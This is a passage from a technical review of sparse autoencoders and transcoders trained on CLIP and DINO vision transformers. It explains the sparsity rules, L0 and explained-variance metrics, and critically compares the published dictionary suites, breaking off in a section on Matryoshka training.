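# Sparsity, dead latents and reconstruction quality of sparse dictionaries trained on vision transformers

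## Vision transformers, sparse dictionaries and the numbers used to judge them

Sparse dictionaries are a tool of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. A network represents each piece of its input as an activation, a long list of numbers that rarely have a clear meaning individually. A sparse dictionary is a separate, much simpler model that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of blue plumage in a network that classifies birds. Researchers developed the method mostly on language models and have since applied it to image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into vectors for tasks such as classification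 and search.

In *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) counted more than 500 active directions per image patch in one version of the encoder CLIP. They cite 12 to 74 per token for the language model GPT-2 Small. How to interpret this gap depends on the network, the dictionary's design and how the researchers counted active directions.

### How a vision transformer represents an image

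The vision transformer, or ViT, applies an architecture built for text to images. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changing the text architecture as little as they could. The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares $P$ pixels wide, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A $16 \times 16$ patch with three colour channels is a list of 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each list into a vector of fixed width $d$, called the patch token, and the network adds a learned position vector for the patch's place in the sequence. The network also puts a CLS token (short for "class") at the start of the sequence. This token starts out identical for every image, and by the last layer it serves as a summary of the whole image.

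Names such as ViT-B/16 give the size of the network (B for Base) and the width of a patch in pixels. The Base model has 12 layers and $d = 768$. For a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, ViT-B/32 uses 50 tokens, ViT-B/16 uses 197 and ViT-B/8 uses 785, including the CLS token.

Each layer updates every token's vector $h$ in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1})) + h_{\ell-1}, \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'_\ell)) + h'_\ell$$

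MSA is self-attention, which moves information between tokens. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, and LN is a rescaling step. MSA and the MLP each add their output to the token's vector, so the vector after any layer equals the original embedding plus all the outputs added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream.

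Most of the vision work uses encoders from two families, CLIP and DINO, which are trained differently. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of $N$ = 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the outputs of an image encoder and a text encoder for the $N$ true pairings and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. DINO uses no text. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) fed different crops of one image to two copies of a network and trained one copy, the student, to match the output of the other, the teacher. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Only the student receives the small crops, so it learns to match the teacher's output for most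 of the image when given only a small part of it.

DINO's loss depends on the CLS token's output, so patch tokens affect it only through attention. The patch features of such models can deteriorate in longer training runs. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025), which presents a later generation of the family, introduced a technique called Gram anchoring to counter this.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

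Interpreting such a network neuron by neuron often fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained this with the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. If each feature has one of these almost perpendicular directions, features interfere with each other. When one is present, others with overlapping directions look faintly present too. Sparsity limits this interference, because when most features are absent from any given input, few of them interfere at once, and a nonlinearity can filter out the faint signals.

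Their demonstration used tiny networks trained to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions cannot each line up with a separate neuron when there are only two neurons, so the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several features.

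Individual entries in the residual stream are even less likely to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weight matrices to match without changing the network's behaviour. Inside an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

Elhage and his co-authors thought it very unclear how far their results from toy models extend to real networks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents superposition as a hypothesis, though it adds that many of the directions researchers have since found are substantially more monosemantic (tied to one concept) than neurons. The argument for superposition also assumes that features are sparse, which is a claim about the data as much as about the network.

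### Autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the overlapping directions from examples. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each of $m$ latents a score, called its pre-activation. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero, which produces the code $z$. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by $z$, plus the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$. This bias represents a typical activation, so the latents only need to represent differences from it. Some papers leave $b_{\text{dec}}$ out of the encoder, which doesn't change what the model can express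 because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb it. Usually $m$ is much larger than the activation dimension $d$. Joseph and colleagues, for example, use an expansion factor of 64, which gives 49,152 latents for 768 dimensions.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $S$ penalises codes with too much activity, $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty, and the optional last term keeps unused latents in play.

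A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but is trained to predict the output of an MLP block from the block's input, so the first term of the loss becomes $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). It therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes an activation at one point. This helps to trace how a latent in one layer affects a latent in a later one. With SAEs, the path runs through all the neurons of the MLPs in between, and the result holds only for the input being analysed. With transcoders, the direct effect is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector, and that dot product is the same for every input.

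In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) the latents at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, brought the design to image encoders. They write the prediction for layer $j$ as

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W_{\text{dec}}^{\,i \to j}$$

and sum the squared errors over all layers. A 12-layer network needs 12 encoders and 78 decoder matrices. Circuit tracing does not require the larger apparatus: *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used ordinary per-layer transcoders for it in the Qwen-3 language models.

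The change of target also changes what the scores measure. The score of an SAE on the residual stream measures how well it reproduces everything that has accumulated there, while a transcoder's score covers only what one MLP adds.

### Five ways to make a code sparse

The oldest of the common designs uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, together with an L1 penalty, $S(z) = \sum_i |z_i|$. The penalty is a substitute for the number of non-zero entries, which changes in jumps and so provides no gradient to train on. Because L1 grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, it pulls every active latent towards zero, an effect that researchers call shrinkage. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the output, by making $z$ smaller and the decoder vectors longer. Designers prevent this by fixing the decoder vectors at length one or by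 weighting the penalty by their length.

TopK removes the penalty and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest scores for each token and set the rest to zero. Many latents may then never be selected, and without countermeasures up to 90% of latents died in their experiments on language models. To counter this, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

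A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ tokens, so tokens average $k$ active latents but individual counts vary. On GPT-2 Small, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, one global threshold replaces the batch rule. This threshold is the smallest score kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches. When a batch mixes CLS and patch tokens, the two kinds can end up with quite different numbers of active latents.

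JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalise the number of active latents directly. A tiny shift in a threshold usually changes nothing for a given token, which leaves the gradient at zero. The average loss over many tokens changes smoothly, so they estimate its slope from the scores within a narrow window around the threshold. The method avoids shrinkage, but Bussmann and colleagues note that researchers cannot set the sparsity in advance and have to search for the value of $\lambda$ that gives the level they want.

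Matryoshka training, after the nested Russian dolls, is compatible with these rules and changes what the latents learn. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and requires the first $m_1$ latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which combines it with BatchTopK, writes the loss as

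$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \big\lVert x - (W^{\text{dec}}_{1:m_j}\, z_{1:m_j} + b_{\text{dec}}) \big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Early latents appear in every term of the sum, so they tend to represent broad concepts, while later ones add detail. Nesting is meant to prevent feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one general latent into many narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that nesting does not guarantee that the same valuable latents reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

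### The scores

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Over a sample of $T$ tokens,

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \#\{\,i : z_i(x_t) \neq 0\,\}$$

Explained variance compares the dictionary's squared error with that of the crudest possible guess, which is to predict the mean activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

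The ratio on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Gao and colleagues report as normalised mean squared error. For transcoders and CLTs, the MLP output replaces $x_t$ in both sums. Cosine similarity, $x \cdot \hat{x} / (\lVert x \rVert \lVert \hat{x} \rVert)$, measures how closely the direction of $\hat{x}$ matches that of $x$, ignoring their lengths. Researchers usually average it over tokens.

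The two fidelity scores can rank transcoders in opposite orders. Among the Prisma transcoders for CLIP, the one at layer 4 has an explained variance of 76% and a cosine similarity of 0.98, while the one at layer 9 has a higher explained variance (98%) but a lower cosine similarity (0.92). Cosine similarity does not subtract the mean, so reproducing a large component common to all activations is enough to raise it. Explained variance pools squared errors, so a few tokens with very large activations can dominate it. Either effect could explain these figures.

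The firing rate $p_i$ of latent $i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. A latent is dead if $p_i = 0$ on a large sample and dense if $p_i$ is high. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the threshold for dense latents at 10% of tokens. The firing rates sum to the sparsity measure, $L_0 = \sum_i p_i$, so a hundred latents that are each active on half of all tokens add 50 to L0.

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample, because a latent for something rare looks dead until that thing appears. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. That is 200,000 images for a dictionary trained on all tokens from ViT-B/32, but 10 million images for one trained only on CLS tokens. ImageNet, the dataset used to train dictionaries in much of this research, has only 1.3 million images, less than a seventh of that number.

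These scores don't measure whether the network still performs its task on the reconstruction. Researchers test that by inserting the dictionary into the network and calculating the loss recovered. The scores also don't measure whether a latent has one meaning, which is the purpose of the Monosemanticity Score.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has four entries, $x = (7, 3, 6, 3)$, and the bias and the mean activation are both $(1, 0, 2, 1)$. Subtracting the mean leaves $(6, 3, 4, 2)$. The dictionary has six latents with directions of length one: the four axes, then $(0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions and has no bias of its own, so the scores are the dot products of these directions with the centered activation, which are 6, 3, 4, 2, 5 and 0.8.

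TopK with $k = 2$ keeps latent 1 at 6 and latent 5 at 5. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = (1,0,2,1) + 6\,(1,0,0,0) + 5\,(0,\,0.6,\,0.8,\,0) = (7, 3, 6, 1)$$

L0 is 2. The error is $(0, 0, 0, 2)$, with squared length 4. The squared distance from the mean is $36 + 9 + 16 + 4 = 65$, so the explained variance on this token is $1 - 4/65 = 0.94$ and the FVU is 0.06. The cosine similarity is 0.98. A dictionary that returned only the mean would have a cosine similarity of 0.88 and an explained variance of zero.

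Other ways of choosing the active latents give other results for the same activation and the same six directions:

| Rule | Active values | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 6 | 1 | 0.55 |
| TopK, $k = 2$, or JumpReLU with thresholds of 4.5 | 6, 5 | 2 | 0.94 |
| ReLU with an encoder bias of −4 | 2, 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| ReLU with no encoder bias | all six | 6 | 0.55 |
| Latents 1, 4 and 5 at their scores | 6, 2, 5 | 3 | 1.00 |

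The ReLU with a bias selects the right two latents but gets their sizes badly wrong, which is a small example of shrinkage. With no bias, all six latents are active. Their directions overlap, so the reconstruction includes parts of the activation twice and is no better than with one latent.

### Why L0 needs company

The same dependence appears in real dictionaries. For patch tokens in the last three layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 (layers 9 to 11, counting from 0), Joseph and colleagues report L0 values of 855, 89 and 829. The layer 10 dictionary was trained with an L1 coefficient hundreds of times larger than those of its neighbours, and it explains 72% of the variance, against 99% for the other two. Its lower L0 reflects that training setting and doesn't show that layer 10 is simpler.

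L0 and reconstruction quality, even taken together, are limited evidence about a dictionary when L0 is close to the width of the activation or the dictionary is extremely wide. A dictionary with 1,536 latents, one for each direction along each of 768 axes, reproduces any activation perfectly with at most 768 of them active, yet it has learned nothing. The L0 values of 829 and 855 exceed 768, so the 99% that goes with them is weak evidence of a good decomposition. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent and reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, without revealing any structure.

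Practical dictionaries fall between these extremes, and widening them also improves reconstruction. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries implies that, at 32 active latents, going from about 131,000 latents to about a million lowers the FVU from roughly 0.42 to 0.36. Two dictionaries of different widths can therefore have different L0 at the same explained variance even if the networks they describe are identical.

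The choice of token matters at least as much. One Prisma dictionary, trained on all tokens of CLIP's layer 1, averages 1,508 active latents per token, but only 27 on the CLS token. At layer 11 the figures are 1,405 and 1,189. The gap probably narrows because the CLS token is identical for every image when it enters the first layer and gains image information only through attention, layer by layer. An average over all tokens almost entirely hides the low CLS count, since 49 of the 50 tokens are patches. Pooling the tokens also affects explained variance. If CLS and patch tokens have different means, the distance between those means counts as variance, and a dictionary can explain part of it merely by telling the two kinds of token apart.

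Chatzoudis and colleagues trained CLTs with 128 active latents per token on CLIP ViT-B/32 and on ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches. On CIFAR-100 images, their TopK variant explained 91% of the variance for ViT-B/32 and 94% for ViT-B/16. They suspect that smaller patches spread the image over more tokens, making each token simpler. The result fits this explanation, but ViT-B/16 also had about four times as many active latents per image (about 25,000 versus 6,400).

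## Sparsity and explained variance measured on released CLIP and DINO dictionaries

In 2024 Hugo Fry released one of the first sparse autoencoders for a vision transformer. Fry trained it on one activation per ImageNet image, the CLS token in a late layer of a large CLIP model. On average 26 latents were active per image, and together they explained 86% of the variance. Fry had barely tuned the training settings, so the method used for language models seemed to work on images with little change.

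Although the dictionary averaged 26 active latents per image, most of its latents fired very rarely, on images with no obvious connection, and their encoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Fry concluded that this cluster amounted to a single feature. A narrower version with 16,384 latents also averaged about 26, but one image activated 6,458 of them. Fry suspected that the dataset was responsible. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 118 are dogs, and a small number of latents may be enough to describe images with so little variety.

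Fry planned to move on to patch tokens in every layer. The developers of Prisma later released dictionaries of that kind.

### The Prisma suite

The suite covers CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO-B, the Base model of the DINO family, with 49,152 latents in every dictionary. The Prisma paper reports training for one pass through ImageNet, which is about 65 million tokens for ViT-B/32. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give more detail on dictionaries of the same width for the same CLIP model in a companion paper, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They tried initial learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and L1 coefficients from $10^{-12}$ to 1.

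The table below covers the residual stream. It includes two released TopK dictionaries that learned from CLS tokens alone.

| Encoder | Rule | Tokens | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ReLU | all | about 1,100 to 2,070 | about 98% |
| CLIP | ReLU | patches, layers 9 and 11 | 855 and 829 | 99% |
| CLIP | ReLU | patches, layer 10 | 89 | 72% |
| CLIP | TopK | all | 64 | 68% to 83% |
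| CLIP | TopK | CLS, layers 9 and 11 | 64 | 86% and 84% |
| DINO | ReLU | all | about 500 to 1,100 | 90% to 99% |

The ReLU dictionaries for all CLIP tokens explain nearly all the variance, but they use more active latents per token than the activation has dimensions. With only 64 active latents, the TopK dictionaries lose between a sixth and a third of the variance. The two CLS dictionaries explain somewhat more variance (83% and 78%) than the all-token ones at the same layers. They were also trained on far more images, at least 110 million, so the comparison doesn't show that the CLS token is easier to reconstruct.

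For the TopK dictionaries on all tokens, Joseph and colleagues list the explained variance layer by layer:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (%) | 83 | 68 | 70 | 80 | 69 | 78 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 78 |

The low scores are at layers 2, 3 and 5, in the first half of the network, but layer 4 scores 80%. Each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives, so changes in CLIP's representation do not easily explain a ten-point rise at layer 4 followed by an eleven-point fall at layer 5. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause. If so, gaps of about ten points between individual dictionaries in this suite are weak evidence of differences between the layers themselves.

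### How the penalty changes the count

With a ReLU dictionary, the researcher sets the L1 coefficient $\lambda$, and training determines L0. Joseph and colleagues trained dictionaries on the outputs of CLIP's first six MLP blocks, using four values of $\lambda$ for each block, so their results show how much L0 can vary within the same network. Each cell gives L0, with the explained variance in brackets.

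| Layer | $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 (89.2%) | 85 (91.0%) | 160 (94.3%) | 598 (98.7%) |
| 1 | 250 (81.7%) | 330 (85.1%) | 593 (90.7%) | 1,479 (98.4%) |
| 2 | 294 (81.7%) | 390 (85.0%) | 691 (90.3%) | 1,939 (98.1%) |
| 3 | 417 (77.7%) | 573 (82.3%) | 973 (88.6%) | 1,978 (98.2%) |
| 4 | 406 (77.1%) | 560 (81.6%) | 985 (88.3%) | 1,975 (98.2%) |
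| 5 | 368 (76.8%) | 507 (81.0%) | 930 (88.2%) | 1,841 (98.3%) |

At layer 0, a tenfold cut in $\lambda$ raises L0 from 57 to 598 and lowers the unexplained share from 10.8% to 1.3%. At layer 3, the same cut raises L0 from 417 to 1,978 and lowers the unexplained share from 22.3% to 1.8%.

Each further percentage point of explained variance requires more extra active latents than the last. At layer 3, going from 77.7% to 82.3% takes about 34 extra active latents per point, going from 82.3% to 88.6% takes about 63, and going from 88.6% to 98.2% takes about 105. The dictionary with the weakest penalty therefore uses more than half of its active latents to explain the last tenth or so of the variance. Neither sparsity nor explained variance can show whether that last tenth contains anything meaningful.

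The same value of $\lambda$ gives very different counts at different layers, partly because the penalty depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose the activations at one layer are $c$ times as large as at another but otherwise identical. Latent values $c$ times as large reconstruct them equally well, and the loss becomes

$$\lVert cx - c\hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c z_i| = c^2 \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c} \sum_i |z_i| \Big)$$

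Multiplying the whole loss by $c^2$ doesn't change which solution is best, so training behaves as if $\lambda$ were $c$ times smaller. Two layers trained with the same $\lambda$ can therefore have quite different effective sparsity penalties.

Comparing layers at similar explained variance avoids this problem. At around 90%, layer 0 needs 85 active latents, layer 1 needs 593 and layer 2 needs 691. Layers 3 to 5 need between 930 and 985 and still reach only about 88%. The MLP outputs in layers 3 to 5 are therefore much harder for these dictionaries to describe sparsely than those in layer 0, whatever the penalty. This may be because attention has mixed information from other patches into each token several times by layer 3, but only once before the first MLP.

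For layers 1 to 5, no ReLU dictionary in the sweep reaches 90% explained variance with fewer than 593 active latents. This is stronger evidence for high counts of active latents in CLIP than any single L0 value, because it holds across a range of sparsity penalties.

At layer 4 with the weakest penalty, an image activates a total of about 94,000 latents over its 50 tokens. The MLP outputs that the dictionary reconstructs contain only 50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers, so the sparse code has more than twice as many non-zero entries as the outputs themselves. With the strongest penalty, the total is about 20,000.

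The steering paper's main text and ablation results concern SAEs on the residual stream, but its table of L0 and explained variance for ReLU dictionaries covers only MLP outputs. The sweep's totals per image should equal 50 times the L0 per token, but at layer 2 with the weakest penalty they are about 9% lower. Measuring the two on different samples of images would produce such a gap, which is too small to affect the comparison between penalties.

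DINO's dictionaries average roughly half as many active latents as CLIP's, but some of them explain only 90% of the variance. In the sweep on CLIP's layer 3, a drop in explained variance from 98.2% to 88.6% is enough to halve L0. Part of DINO's apparent advantage in sparsity could therefore come from lower fidelity, and a fair comparison would need both encoders at the same explained variance. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng note that there is no standard protocol for comparing SAEs on vision models. They trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five Base-size encoders under controlled conditions, and report that the encoder accounts for most of the variance in their results. That makes a real difference between DINO and CLIP plausible, though Prisma's numbers can't establish its size.

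### What the figure of 500 active latents means

Prisma's developers trained most of their patch-only dictionaries with L1 coefficients between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-7}$. Even at $10^{-7}$, the values of a token's active latents would have to sum to ten million for the penalty to add 1 to the loss. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to encourage sparsity, so the L0 of these dictionaries is a poor guide to how few latents they need.

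These dictionaries do not have the highest L0 counts in the suite, although they should if the penalty alone determined L0. At layer 11, the patch-only dictionary averages 829 active latents and the all-token dictionary averages 1,405. Other parts of the set-up, such as the learning rate, the scaling of the activations or the starting values of the encoder, must also affect the count.

The exception among the patch-only dictionaries is the much sparser one at layer 10, with a coefficient of $10^{-4}$. Other dictionaries for the same CLIP model fall between these extremes. The model card *CLIP-B-32 Sparse Autoencoder x64 vanilla* (Joseph, 2024) lists a layer 9 dictionary with the same coefficient, an L0 of 122 and an explained variance of 77%. For layer 8, with half that coefficient, Joseph reports an L0 of 511 and an explained variance of 88%.

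Layer 9 shows most clearly how much depends on the dictionary:

| Dictionary for layer 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, patch tokens, very weak penalty | 855 | 99% |
| ReLU, all tokens, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 122 | 77% |
| TopK, all tokens, $k = 64$ | 64 | 83% |
| TopK, CLS token, $k = 64$ | 64 | 86% |

All four rows use the same network and layer, yet L0 ranges from 64 to 855. The TopK dictionary for all tokens also beats the more heavily penalised ReLU dictionary on both scores. Some of the high counts therefore come from the ReLU design, so a claim about how many latents it takes to represent CLIP's activations has to specify both the training method and the fidelity.

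"More than 500 active latents per patch" accurately describes dictionaries that were under little pressure to be sparse. In the later layers of CLIP's residual stream, ReLU dictionaries use roughly 90 to 120 active latents to explain about three quarters of the variance, around 500 to explain 88%, and more than 800 to explain 98% or 99%. The comparison with GPT-2 that made the figure prominent is valid only if the language dictionaries have similar reconstruction quality.

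The published L0 counts also differ. Joseph and colleagues report an L0 of 300 to 700 for patch tokens in the text of the steering paper. Prisma's tables list 829 and 855 for patch-only dictionaries in the late layers, and at least about 1,100 for the dictionaries on all tokens. The layer 8 dictionary, with an L0 of 511, falls within the range in the text, so that range may describe dictionaries with a stronger penalty than those in Prisma's tables.

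The sources also conflict on the length of training. Both model cards list ten epochs, but both papers describe one. Ten epochs would mean about 650 million tokens instead of 65 million, enough to change how well a dictionary of this width fits. The cards might list a planned maximum that the runs never reached.

### A larger CLIP model with 32 active latents

A second public suite instead fixes a low number of active latents in advance. In *CLIP ViT L scope*, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal trained eight TopK dictionaries with $k = 32$ on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers, 1,024-dimensional activations and 257 tokens per image. Each dictionary has 65,536 latents and was trained on 4.5 million images from LAION-2B, a web image dataset. That comes to 1.2 billion tokens, about 18 times as many as in one pass through ImageNet with ViT-B/32.

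The model card gives an expansion factor of 16, but 65,536 latents for 1,024 dimensions is a factor of 64, the same as in Prisma. The factor would be 16 if measured against the 4,096 neurons in each of the network's MLP blocks.

Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal also calculate explained variance differently from the standard formula. They measure how far each entry lies from the average of the 1,024 entries in the same activation, whereas the standard formula measures how far each activation lies from the average activation of all tokens. They also average the resulting score over tokens instead of pooling the errors. On raw activations, this method could inflate the result, because a large component common to all tokens would count as variance and the dictionary's bias alone could reproduce it.

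In this case the difference is small, because they first normalise the activations so that each dimension has a mean of about zero and a variance of about one. The total variance is then close to 1,024, and dividing the reported squared error by 1,024 gives an estimate of the standard unexplained share. At layer 8, for example, the error is 357.58, which gives $1 - 357.58/1024 = 65.1\%$. The estimates for all eight layers are within three points of the published scores:

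| Layer | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published explained variance (%) | 76.3 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 73.1 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Estimate from the squared error (%) | 73.8 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 70.7 |

With 32 active latents, a dictionary can explain 64% to 76% of the variance in every part of the network sampled. Prisma's TopK dictionaries explain 68% to 83% with 64. One shouldn't read much into the gap, since the two suites also differ in images, network size and number of patches. The normalisation also matters because it gives every dimension equal weight, so a dictionary can't score highly by reproducing only a few dimensions with very large variance.

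The lowest score in the larger model is at layer 8, about a third of the way through. Prisma's low TopK scores are also in the first half of the network, and the hardest outputs in its MLP sweep are at layers 3 to 5 of 12. The sweep ends at layer 5, so we can't tell from it whether later MLP outputs become easier again. Still, in three sets of dictionaries with different training rules or data, the activations become harder to describe sparsely soon after the first few layers.

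### The CLS token becomes richer with depth

In Prisma's all-token dictionaries, the CLS token's L0 climbs steeply between layers 1 and 11. Joseph and colleagues place the change from a sparse to a rich representation at around layers 6 and 7. Their sweep over MLP outputs shows that the timing depends heavily on the penalty. These are the CLS counts:

| $\lambda$ | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
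|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 3 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 31 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8 | 7 | 21 | 16 | 36 | 93 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 36 | 89 | 365 | 629 | 1,114 | 1,285 |

The CLS token passes 1,000 active latents at layer 4 with the weakest penalty, but has only 31 at layer 5 with the strongest. The CLS count changes far more with the penalty than the average over all tokens. At layer 4, lowering $\lambda$ from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-5}$ doubles the overall L0 but multiplies the CLS count by 31.

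The size of the activations could explain this. The steering paper notes that the CLS token has a low norm at layer 0, meaning its activation vector is short. By the scaling argument above, the same penalty has a stronger effect on a token with small activations, so a low CLS count can reflect a short vector as well as a simple one. The tables give explained variance only for all tokens together, so they don't show whether the 16 latents active on the CLS token at layer 4 reconstruct it well or lose most of it.

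The larger CLIP model allows a check without an L1 penalty. Its dictionaries always use 32 latents per token, so the number active on the CLS token can't grow with depth, but different images can activate a wider variety of latents. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal passed 500,000 images through each dictionary and examined the first 2,048 latents. At layer 2, only two of these latents (0.1%) were active on the CLS token of ten or more images. The share rose to 4% at layer 11 and 20% at layer 20, then fell to 16% at layer 22. This is consistent with the CLS token gathering image information gradually through attention.

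### Central patches are harder to describe

Joseph and colleagues averaged L0 separately for each patch position in ViT-B/32's 7 × 7 grid and found more active latents near the centre of the image than at the edges. The pattern holds from layer 0 to layer 11. They interpret it as a sign that central patches contain more information, and its persistence as evidence that patch tokens keep some of their spatial character through the final layer. The number of active latents also varies widely between patches, which they link to some tokens with unusually large activations.

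In the ViT-L/14 suite, every token has exactly 32 active latents, so a patch that is harder to reconstruct gets a larger error rather than more latents. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal observed that the dictionaries reconstructed outer patches more accurately than central ones throughout training. They suggest that this is because the middle of a photograph usually contains the main object and so has more to describe. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, which announced the suite, presents this as a preliminary finding without rigorous support.

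The agreement is some evidence that central patches are harder to encode, because the two teams used different networks, datasets and sparsity rules. However, both measurements depend on the size of the activations. Larger activations weaken the effect of an L1 penalty, which raises L0. They also raise the squared error of a TopK dictionary, even if it captures the same share of the variance. If central patches have larger or more variable activations, they would produce both results without being any more complex. Computing explained variance separately for each position would remove most of this effect. Testing photographs with the main object near the edge would then show whether the harder patches are those on the object or those in the middle of the grid.

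## Comparisons of training methods on the same image activations

The dictionaries released for one layer of CLIP differ in rule, penalty and training tokens, so we can't tell from them how much of the density comes from the training method. Measuring that requires studies that hold the activations fixed and change only the dictionary. One such study, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), used patch tokens from DINOv2, a later member of the DINO family. Each dictionary had 2,000 latents, with about 200 active per token. The ReLU dictionary explained 84% of the variance, and the TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained 90%. Replacing ReLU therefore removed about a third of the unexplained variance at the same L0. Some of that gain probably comes from avoiding shrinkage rather than choosing better latents.

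### Matryoshka training on CLIP embeddings

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, compared methods on the final image embedding of CLIP ViT-L/14, a single vector of 768 numbers per image. They trained on the captioned-image dataset CC3M and tested on ImageNet. Their Matryoshka SAE nests the number of active latents, whereas the version in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* nests the size of the dictionary. The encoder scores all latents once. Training then keeps the $k_1$ highest scores, the $k_2$ highest and so on, decodes each selection separately, and adds up the errors:

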